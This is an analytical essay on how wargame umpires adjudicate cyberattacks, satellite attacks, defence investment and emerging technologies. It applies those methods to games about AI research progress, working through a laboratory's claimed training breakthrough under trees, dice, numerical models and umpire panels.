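A team with access still has to roll for the effect. On one die, a 1 or 2 might do nothing, a 3 or 4 might slow the network, and a 5 or 6 might stop it. The team that prepared for three turns would then have a 22 per cent chance overall of stopping the network. Separate rolls give players more to decide than a single roll with the same odds. A team that fails to get in can choose another target, while one that gets in but does no damage may still have revealed itself.

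The umpire should set the duration of an outage in hours or days and then convert it into turns. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a NATO crisis game in which five turns covered about 24 hours. A two-day outage would outlast that entire game, but in an AI game with three-month turns it would end before anybody could respond. The defender should also influence the duration. If the defender has an even chance of repairing the network each turn, the outage lasts two turns on average, and players can spend resources to improve the odds.

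Discovery needs two rolls because a defender may notice an attack without learning who was responsible. Libicki considered the difficulty of identifying attackers a serious obstacle to deterrence. For the second roll, the umpire might secretly roll a ten-sided die and name the real attacker on a 1 to 6, nobody on a 7 or 8, and an innocent team on a 9 or 10. When a team is named, there is a 75 per cent chance that it is the real attacker. Players should know this figure but not the roll, so that they have to decide whether the odds are good enough to retaliate.

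### Cards, tables and expert cells

Cards are a quick way to adjudicate a cyberattack. In a simple card game from the Naval Postgraduate School, players have attack and defence values, and each character has a special ability. The General doubles all attack values for a turn, while the Hacker reduces the number of actions the target can take next turn. Students can learn that a cyberattack may delay an opponent instead of destroying equipment. But a single attack value doesn't show whether a team spent a year preparing or started this morning.

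A probability table can account for preparation, the quality of the defence and the type of target, but its numbers lack supporting data. For conventional weapons, an umpire can use physics. ExecutiveGov reports that in GE 26, an Air Force game in March 2026 with more than 150 participants, physics-based models and simulations informed the rulings on six moves, each representing 24 hours. Such models can calculate whether a missile has the range to reach a ship, but not whether a network administrator will notice an intruder.

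An expert cell, a small group that rules on cyber actions for the umpire, can consider the particular network and how its owner has protected it, but it is slower. Epstein's AI umpires were steadier when they started from a rulebook number, so the table could supply the odds and the experts could move them by up to, say, 20 percentage points. An umpire with dozens of cyber actions to resolve could use cards for minor ones and save the cell for attacks that might decide the game.

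### Satellites

Several countries have destroyed satellites in tests, but only their own, so umpires have little evidence of how a government would respond to losing one in a crisis. Attacks also differ in how easily the attacker or the owner can undo them, and the rules should reflect this.

| Attack | What the owner loses | When the loss ends | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | The signal in one region | When the attacker stops | None |
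| Cyberattack on the control system | Use of the satellite | When the owner repairs the system | Other owners may fix the same flaw |
| Destruction | The satellite | When the owner launches another | Debris |

An umpire can turn a jammed satellite's token face down and make the attacker spend resources every turn to keep it there. The attacker can then offer to stop jamming in exchange for a concession, which it can't do after destroying the satellite. If the game is about fighting without satellites, the umpire can simply announce the loss. LeMay Center's *AFD35 Wargame Pressure-Tests Tomorrow’s Doctrine* reports that teams in AFD35's long-range strike scenarios had to plan for precision attacks with degraded satellite navigation.

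Debris from a destroyed satellite threatens everyone's satellites, including the attacker's. When China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in 2007, it created more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. In a game that covers a few weeks, debris would rarely hit anything, so its main effect should be diplomatic. In a game that covers decades, the umpire can put debris markers on an orbit. Each marker adds one percentage point to the chance that any satellite there fails in a turn. With three markers, each satellite has a 17 per cent chance of failing within six turns, so a team with 20 satellites there should expect to lose about three. Facilitators should tell players that this exaggerates the real danger.

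Satellites also break down without anyone attacking them. If the umpire never includes ordinary faults, players will know that every failure is an attack. Suppose a team has 20 satellites, each with a 1 per cent chance of a fault per turn. At least one will develop a fault in 18 per cent of turns. If a rival also has a 10 per cent chance each turn of secretly disabling a satellite, a team that sees a failure should put the chance of an attack at only about 38 per cent. The team can look for more evidence, accuse the rival anyway or wait to see whether it happens again.

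### Hedgemony and the cost of modernisation

Players in defence investment games decide what a country should buy for a future war. RAND's *Hedgemony* (2020) describes a tabletop game in which players represent the United States and its main partners and competitors. Each player has military forces with defined capabilities and a pool of resources that renews periodically. Players first outline a strategy, then have to carry it out with the forces, money and time available. The board divides the world into the regions of US military commands. Dice and cards add chance events.

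According to The Washington Times (2020), RAND developed the game after Defense Secretary James Mattis asked for help with the 2018 National Defense Strategy. Pentagon staff often work on one part of the budget, such as the size of the force or its readiness. RAND's Michael Spirtas said that only the secretary looks at the whole budget, and the game lets other people do so too. The Marine Corps War College later used it to teach resource management over two days.

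In Hedgemony, modernisation competes with readiness, so a player who prepares for a distant war may be weaker in this year's crisis. An AI game could apply the same rule to governments by making them pay for a national AI project from the budget that also covers cyber defence and aid to allies. The rule for capabilities is harder to reuse. Hedgemony's designers could define what a modernised force can do because armed forces already know roughly what they are buying.

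The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, studied the same subject with matrix games, a freer format in which players argue for what their actions should achieve and others argue against them before the umpire rules. It chose this format because great powers could modernise in so many ways over such long periods that their strategies were hard to model (Atlantic Council, 2020). Its *Competitive Strategy Insights from Wargames Report* (2020) found that when American players invested in advanced conventional weapons, the experts playing China and Russia often didn't try to match them. They instead spent money on proxy forces, cyber operations, propaganda and, in China's case, the Belt and Road infrastructure programme.

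A game that let rivals respond only by moving along the same technology tree could not have produced this result. The result depended on what a few experts thought China and Russia would do, so it is weak evidence about the two countries' real plans. But it is a good reason to let a team that is losing an AI race do something other than more AI research.

### NATO's cards for systems that do not exist

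NATO's Disruptive Technology Assessment Game (DTAG) tests whether a future system would change a military plan, assuming the system works. Designers describe each imagined system on an Idea of Systems card. A blue team and a red team, each made up of officers and technical experts, plan an operation and choose which cards to use. They then present their plans to each other, and a challenge board leads the discussion. Van Elst's *Concept Development Assessment Games* gives the rule for players as "No winners, no losers". Analysts record what the teams say about each card.

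In May 2011, technicians, analysts and officers from eight NATO and partner countries played four scenarios in Madrid, according to HCSS's *Michel Rademaker will lead a Disruptive Technology Assessment Game in Madrid* (2011). The game was meant to find systems whose underlying technologies deserved further study. *Table Top Assessment Games* (Cucinschi, 2024) likewise places this type of game at the stage when planners select technologies to develop. Learning in a game that officers have no use for a system costs much less than learning it after paying for a prototype.

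*2010 Methodology for Assessing Disruptions (MAD) Game Part I Report and Analysis* (Adlakha-Hutcheon, Hazen and colleagues, 2012) describes how Canada's defence research agency adapted the game into two parts. In the first part, held in Ottawa in October 2010, 24 participants invented systems for situations such as rescuing a kidnapped official and stopping pirates. Two teams of scientists with military advisers tested their cards against a red team of officers, who looked for weaknesses. The event produced 47 cards, of which 18 came from the science teams, 13 from the red team and 16 from individuals.

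For the second part, the designers planned to have teams write a plan without the cards, then give them the cards and see what changed. A larger change would indicate a more disruptive system. This measure is attractive because nobody has to estimate how many casualties an imaginary weapon would cause. But people often improve a plan when they revisit it, even without new technology, so some teams should get extra planning time but no card. If six teams in ten change their plans after receiving a card and two in ten change them after extra time alone, the card probably caused only four of the six changes.

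Adlakha-Hutcheon and colleagues concluded that confrontation with the red team helped produce better ideas and expose weak ones. They also found that teams could become too interested in winning, and proposed a third step in which both sides would improve the cards together. Nordic defence researchers used similar cards in their NordTech games. They selected the 11 systems with the highest overall impact for further assessment, according to FFI's *Emerging technology concepts and defence planning in the Nordic countries*.

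None of this shows that a system can be built. Bogner (2010), describing an earlier Canadian game, reports that scientists and officers commonly ask how they can be sure a technology will deliver in reality. The game leaves that question to engineers. Participants also have trouble imagining a very different world. Van Der Hulst, writing about a later Dutch game, notes that players in earlier sessions had struggled to abandon their current way of thinking.

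The designer of an AI game could use the cards to prepare for claims that the game does not model. Before the main game, AI researchers would write cards for advances they consider possible, and a second group would look for weaknesses in each. The umpire would then have a deck of claims that the second group had already examined. The odds of achieving each advance would still need a separate judgement.

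### The cyberspace exercise on research priorities

RAND's "Day After" exercises of the 1990s directly addressed what research to fund. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* explains that the method had earlier been used to study nuclear proliferation. Participants worked through a future crisis and its aftermath, then returned to the present to discuss how the government should prepare. In the first cyberspace version, senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry faced attacks on information systems during a major regional conflict.

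*An exploration of cyberspace security R&D investment strategies for DARPA* (Anderson and Hearn, 1996) describes a second version of the exercise, held in Washington on 23 March 1996 with about 60 people. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, sponsored it to get participants' views on which research would make the networks behind American infrastructure safer. The exercise produced expert opinions about priorities. Participants did not carry out the research in the game, so nobody had to decide whether a project succeeded.

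Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) concluded in *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* that participants in the related exercises took the danger far more seriously as they learned about and discussed it. They also acknowledged that commercial developers might fix the weaknesses, so the threat could remain hypothetical. The participants' growing concern may have come from better knowledge, but the organisers had also just led them through a crisis in which the attacks worked. A designer can use this method to choose which projects belong in an AI game, but it is better to ask people who have not just played through a disaster to estimate those projects' odds of success.

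### When the umpires refloated the fleet

In 2002, the US military held Millennium Challenge, an exercise costing about $250 million that combined live forces with computer simulation. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so the Americans couldn't intercept them, then attacked with missiles and small boats and sank 16 American ships in the simulation. The umpires refloated the fleet and later restricted what the enemy could do. Van Riper stepped down as commander and complained that the exercise had become scripted.

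The organisers had a practical reason to continue, since thousands of troops were waiting to take part. But once umpires have overruled a successful attack, the rest of the exercise is poor evidence that the side they rescued would have won. If a team in an AI game reaches superintelligence in the second turn by a method the designer didn't expect, the umpire can record that ending and discuss it. The group can then restart from an earlier turn under an announced rule change.

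### Advanced AI in recent defence games

In AFD35, teams invested a limited budget in AI and automation, quantum science, biotechnology and other fields, which the Air Force had spent six months studying beforehand. Investments unlocked capabilities, which teams used to design a force and fight with it. The LeMay Center wrote that this stopped teams from trying to "wish" a solution into existence. Teams risked investing in the wrong field, but the center's account mentions no failed projects, so they apparently did not risk their research producing nothing.

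The LeMay Center's clearest lesson was that concentrating on one advantage is risky. A team could build the most lethal strike force and still lose if it had neglected air base defence or supplies. Players saw this when the game jumped forward in time after they had set their defences. If a company has spent everything on capability, an AI game could likewise jump ahead six months to show the consequences of its weak security.

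The schedule had teams invest in technology in the first turn, before lunch on the first day, and use what they had bought in later turns. This suits a game about doctrine, but it means an AI system acquired in the first turn couldn't speed up research in the second.

The National Security Institute at George Mason University instead used a real AI system. In November 2025, 15 NATO defence attachés and other military representatives played against an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT acting as Russia in an Arctic crisis. The designers told the model to weigh Russian priorities, the influence of different institutions and the risk of escalation, then make one national decision each turn. Everyone could watch what the AI did, so the designers didn't have to guess how capable it was. The attachés and outside experts on Russia then judged whether its behaviour was realistic.

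They found that the AI combined military, economic and diplomatic pressure coherently and created real disagreements among the allies. But it was more measured than they expected Russia to be, and never made a direct nuclear threat. Wolfe attributes this partly to the instructions, which penalised escalation. The rules also added 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight after a NATO attack, but such small adjustments hardly changed the AI's behaviour. The instructions therefore acted as rules of the game, and the people who wrote them could not tell in advance how much each one would matter.

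The exercise also tested only the model its designers had chosen. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three months earlier, and a game set in 2028 would need a much stronger model than either. Running a current model can show players the minimum that a future system should be able to do, but an umpire still has to decide what more the future system can do.

Other defence events in 2026 used AI without making its progress part of the game. In GE 26, the Air Force used the WarMatrix system to speed up analysis and record decisions. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day meeting of 14 technology executives that aimed to speed up the adoption of AI agents. DefenseScoop (2026) reports on an Air Force experiment with several AI tools for managing battles, in which operators gave developers immediate feedback. Experiments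 like this are the best source for a card describing what today's AI can do, because they test the AI on the work it will do in the game.

### What an AI game can borrow

If a missile hits 45 targets out of 50 in tests, the umpire can put its success rate at 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 78 to 97. That rate will stay about the same from turn to turn unless the enemy finds a defence. But an AI system can speed up later research, so the umpire has to recalculate the odds of a breakthrough after each major advance. If research runs at four times its original pace, a 15.9 per cent chance of a breakthrough per turn becomes 50 per cent.

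This also limits when an umpire can ignore effects that seem too small to matter. A jammer that delays a landing by six hours has no further effect once the landing succeeds. But a small improvement in an AI researcher might make no difference this turn and still help produce a larger improvement next turn, so the umpire should record it even if nothing visible happens.

Separate rulings on access, effect, duration and discovery carry over well to AI. The umpire can ask whether the team has built a new system, what it does in practice, how long the advantage lasts and who finds out. Comparing plans made with and without a card also works, provided the AI is a tool that players use rather than a system that does research. Governments could plan their response to an AI that writes software, for example, without anyone estimating when it will arrive.

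Rules for one-use weapons suit a cyberattack that an AI system discovers, but not the system itself. Once defenders fix the flaw, the attack stops working for everyone. When rivals learn how a company trained a better model, the model still works as well as before, and the company loses only its lead. An umpire who adapts a cyber card for a research breakthrough should therefore leave the owner's capability unchanged and improve the rivals' odds.

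## One breakthrough resolved by each method

Suppose a laboratory in a game with three-month turns has four research units and 100 units of compute. A blockade has just cut its chip deliveries from 10 units a turn to 5. The laboratory's player then announces a training method that needs a tenth of the compute.

The four research units normally produce three months of progress a turn, and each level of the technology tree takes 12 months. Most of the rulings below assume that effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, so a tenfold saving in compute equals a year of progress.

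### The rulings

A tree drawn before the game probably doesn't include this method. An umpire who follows the tree strictly must either refuse the claim or treat it as the next level. The second ruling gains the laboratory nothing, because the level still takes four turns. The blockade makes no difference either, because the number of chips isn't a factor in the tree.

With dice, the laboratory can put all four research units on the method and roll one die for each, counting a 5 or 6 as a success. The attempt has a 41 per cent chance of working if the project needs two successes and an 11 per cent chance if it needs three. It is worth an average of 4.9 months with the easier target and 1.3 months with the harder one, compared with three months for ordinary research. Every laboratory should therefore announce breakthroughs like this one if the project needs two successes, and none should if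 it needs three. A laboratory that tries for six turns has a 96 per cent chance of at least one breakthrough with the easier target and 51 per cent with the harder one.

In a numerical model, the method counts as a tenfold rise in effective compute and is worth the full 12 months. Because of the lost chips, the laboratory has 120 units of compute after a year instead of 140, which sets it back 12 × log₁₀(140/120), or 0.8 months. If research speed scales with the square root of compute, slower experiments add about another half-month of delay. The gain from the method is therefore about nine times the loss from the first year's missing chips.

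That comparison holds only while the laboratory keeps the method to itself. Once its rivals copy the method, everybody's effective compute is ten times higher, and the laboratory still has 14 per cent fewer chips than it would have had without the blockade. The model also can't show whether the method works, because somebody has to enter the tenfold gain as an input.

An umpire panel first decides whether to believe the claim. If the current model took 20 units of compute to train, the panel can ask the laboratory to train an equally good one with two units. Suppose three umpires put the chance of success at 3, 5 and 10 per cent and settle on the median, 5. They add a 10 per cent chance that the method only halves the compute, which is worth 3.6 months of progress. The attempt is worth about one month on average. If the panel requires the laboratory to commit one research unit for the turn,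 the laboratory gives up three quarters of a month of ordinary progress, so the trade is roughly fair.

| Method | Chance of the full 12 months | Chance of no gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tree | 0% | 100% | 0 months |
| Four dice, two successes needed | 41% | 59% | 4.9 months |
| Four dice, three successes needed | 11% | 89% | 1.3 months |
| Numerical model, claim accepted | 100% | 0% | 12 months |
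| Umpire panel | 5% | 85% | 1 month |

These gains don't account for the research the laboratory gives up to make the attempt. The tree and the model involve no randomness, yet they give the most extreme answers.

### Time, arguments and second runs

An umpire can read a tree in seconds and roll four dice in under a minute. A model may also run in seconds, but CSIAC points out that rigid systems are fast only if they get their input reasonably quickly, and here the umpire must first convert "a tenth of the compute" into a number the model can use. A panel might need ten minutes.

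A ten-minute debate takes up a lot of adjudication time in a big game. Burns and colleagues record that in the Naval War College game with 683 orders per move, the adjudicators might spend a third of their time sorting the orders. If they had two hours in total, they would have to rule on an order about every seven seconds in the time left, and one such debate involving all of them would use up the time for about 85 orders. The Navy Warfare Development Command avoids this problem by playing by email. It gives players two weeks to plan each move and its staff two weeks to rule on it, which would be long enough for a proper technical review of the laboratory's claim.

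Players also argue about different things under each method. They can object that the designer drew the tree badly, but by then it is too late to redraw it. With dice, the useful argument is about the target, before anyone rolls. Some players will object to using dice at all. Mouat (2025), in *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, notes that people may associate dice with childish games or confuse risk with gambling.

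A player can challenge a model's inputs, and the laboratory's player has an odd incentive to argue that ordinary AI progress is slow. If effective compute normally grew only fivefold a year, the same saving would be worth 17 months instead of 12. With a panel, players can dispute everything, and experts often do. Pete Pellegrino told the Naval War College forum that players push back when results go against their expectations, partly because the adjudicators can see information that the players can't.

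If a facilitator runs the game again, the tree gives the same ruling, so any difference comes from the players. With dice, the odds stay the same but the result may well change. At a 41 per cent chance of success, two runs produce different outcomes 48 per cent of the time, so organisers learn very little from a single repeat. A new panel may set different odds, which shows how much the ruling depended on the panel's members. With a model, the organisers can change one input and see exactly how much the answer changes.

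*The First Battle of the Next War* (2023) describes a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that CSIS, an American think tank, ran 24 times. In most scenarios, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but suffered heavy losses. According to the copy of the report that The Republic of Agora (2023) published, the designers used analytical rules instead of personal judgement to determine the results of combat, and kept the same rules throughout. They played the most likely scenario three times, then varied their assumptions. A sponsor can therefore compare the runs without wondering whether the umpire had become more lenient. However, a mistake in the rules would have affected all 24 runs.

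### Does the method change the results?

Very few studies have compared adjudication methods. For *On Benchmarking and Validation in Wargames*, Wilden, Nasim and colleagues searched for papers on adjudication and benchmarking published since 2012. They found 53, kept 14, and concluded that the field had no universal method of analysis or benchmarking. They searched only one academic database, so they will have missed many military reports. Military organisations also make comparison difficult. The Naval Postgraduate School ran 92 games between 2009 and the 2022 forum, and it typically builds a new adjudication model for each game.

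Intelligence Rising could have provided a comparison. Its three facilitators ran 20, 19 and 15 games of the online version, some of them jointly, and ruled slightly differently. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't compare the facilitators' results with one another, or the early free-form games with the structured ones.

Epstein found no earlier study that compared the wargaming methods while holding everything else fixed, so ran one. The 378 actions came from an exercise about the aftermath of a July 2026 break-in by AI agents to Hugging Face's servers. In each scripted game, seven roles acted over six monthly turns. Each action included the player's own estimate of its chance of success and arguments for and against.

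The rulebook converted estimated chances of success into targets for a 20-sided die. In one example, a player estimated a 60 per cent chance, which set the target at 9, and the arguments added 2 to the roll, so a roll of 10 succeeded. An AI umpire set its own target of 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the same roll failed.

| Who set the target | Outcomes that differ from the rulebook's | Successes out of 378 |
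|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | None | 271 |
| One AI umpire, adjusting the rulebook | 18 to 20 | 258 to 279 |
| One AI umpire, alone | 38 to 47 | 251 to 287 |
| Panel of four AI umpires | 40 | 279 |

The ranges cover different AI models and ways of running them. An umpire working alone changed about twice as many outcomes as one that started from the rulebook. But much of this was inconsistency, since the same umpire also gave some different outcomes on a second run. For the two solo umpires that Epstein ran again, about 12 per cent of outcomes differed from the rulebook's, and Epstein attributes only 4 to 5 percentage points of that to something other than the umpires' inconsistency.

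The changes still affected what the exercise seemed to show. One published finding, that the players adopted a condition on releasing future AI agents, rested on 190 rulings and appeared in all nine games the first time each adjudicator ruled. Another, that the next generation of agents resumed its predecessors' work, rested on only 15 rulings and appeared in six of the nine games under the rulebook and all nine under the panel.

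The experiment is less informative about a claim like the laboratory's, because its rulebook based the odds partly on the player's own estimate. Suppose the laboratory's player gives three arguments for the method and one against. Under the rulebook, the chance of success is 50 per cent if the player claims 40, and 90 per cent if the player claims 80. With an investment table, a player's confidence wouldn't raise the odds. The experiment also had no human umpires, and its scripted players couldn't react to a ruling. Nobody knew which rulings were right, so Epstein could measure how steady each method was but not how accurate.

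*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) compared an AI umpire with three human umpires on 500 decisions from 25 historical wargames. Agreement ranged from 0.87 to 0.91, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This suggests that an AI umpire can rule much as people do on familiar military problems. It doesn't show whether the AI or the humans would rule differently with a table, or whether they would agree about an untested training method.

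Experienced wargamers disagree about how much the method matters. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that the common methods become unreliable on novel problems for which there is little experience or data, which describes AI research. Jeremy Sepinsky argued at the 2022 forum that more detailed models add little because most of a game's inaccuracy comes from people's inability to predict their own future decisions. That may be true of a combat model that is already roughly correct, but here the laboratory gains nothing under one method and a year under another, and the players' later decisions will depend on the ruling.

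### The test that is missing

Nobody appears to have given human umpires the same technical claims under different methods and checked who was right. Organisers could do this with claims about real AI research that events will settle within six months, such as whether a laboratory will publish a method that halves the compute for a certain task. They would randomly assign umpires to set odds using a fixed table, an adjustable table, their own judgement or a panel, then compare the odds with what happened. Asking the same umpires again after a few weeks would measure their consistency.

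Epstein plans a smaller check, in which two wargamers will rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the AI's decisions. This would be the first evidence about which rulings people consider right. But if the rulebook and a free umpire disagree on about 12 per cent of outcomes, a random sample of 40 would contain only about five disputed cases. The check would be more useful if it deliberately included more of them.

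Testing whether the method changes how whole games end would take much longer. Detecting a difference between 80 and 60 per cent safe endings takes about 80 games per method, or 320 games for four methods. Intelligence Rising's games averaged about 4.7 hours, so 320 games would take roughly 1,500 hours.

A smaller test would be to stop one game just after the laboratory's announcement and give the same position to 12 new groups. Three groups would play on under each ruling: no gain, a failed trial, a halving of the compute, or the full tenfold saving. This wouldn't show which ruling was realistic, and three groups per ruling are too few to measure small effects. But if all 12 games went much the same way, the designer could stop worrying about the exact odds. AI players could repeat the test hundreds of times, although the results might reflect how AI players behave more than how people do.

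### Combining the methods

Designers can combine methods. CSIAC's *Hybrid Adjudication* points out that designers often choose a method out of necessity, and their game can then lose the strengths of the others. Intelligence Rising combines a tree, research units, dice and a facilitator. It also mixes methods for American elections, where the facilitator rolls a die every two turns but takes into account the economy, civil unrest and foreign interference.

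For AI research, a designer could use a tree for the expected path, a model for the speed of ordinary progress, dice for the timing of uncertain events and umpires for claims that the rules don't cover. In the laboratory's case, a spreadsheet first cuts the chip deliveries to 5. The panel sets the odds at 5 per cent for the full saving and 10 per cent for a halving, and assigns one research unit to the trial. The other three units produce 2.25 months of ordinary progress. The umpire then rolls a 4 on percentile dice, so the method works as announced and the laboratory gains 14.25 months of progress in a three-month turn.

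### When the parts disagree

If the laboratory was ten months into a level, this gain carries it to the end of that level and through all of the next. A tree that allows only one level per turn would rule this out, but the umpire should follow the model on speed, because the designer added the model to set the speed. The tree should still determine what the laboratory has to do next, including any products and safety research it skipped. If the model carries the laboratory past the last box, the umpire should add a level or move on to the consequences of what the laboratory has built, since the end of the diagram is not a limit on AI.

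Dice can contradict the model less visibly. Suppose the model gives a team three months of progress a turn, but the team must roll two successes on four dice to receive it. The team then averages 1.2 months a turn, and the game runs at less than half the speed the designer intended. The designer can make each successful roll worth 7.4 months, which restores the average, or let ordinary progress happen automatically and roll only for events that the model leaves out.

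The umpires may also credit a discovery that the model already includes, and so count it twice. In a normal year, the laboratory's chips grow by 40 per cent, so better software must supply about a sevenfold gain to make effective compute grow tenfold. New training methods are part of that sevenfold gain. The panel has to decide whether this method is an extra discovery or one from the model's trend that has arrived early. If it is early, the laboratory should get its 12 months now, but its ordinary software progress should then slow down, or in the extreme case stop for about 14 months, until the old trend catches up.

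The umpire should settle these questions before anybody rolls, and the roll should then stand. Players soon lose confidence in a model if the umpire overrules it whenever the result looks odd, so the facilitator should explain at the start who can overrule it and on what grounds. If the odds come from an adjustable table, the umpires could start from the 11 per cent for three successes and lower it to 5 per cent after hearing the objections.

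Epstein recommends keeping a mechanical record of everything that rules can check, and reporting how much of the result depended on judgement. In this game, the laboratory makes about 10 months of ordinary progress in the year after the blockade begins and gains 12 more from the training method, so more than half its progress comes from one ruling and one roll. The facilitator should therefore also show in the debrief where the laboratory would have finished if the roll had been 50.
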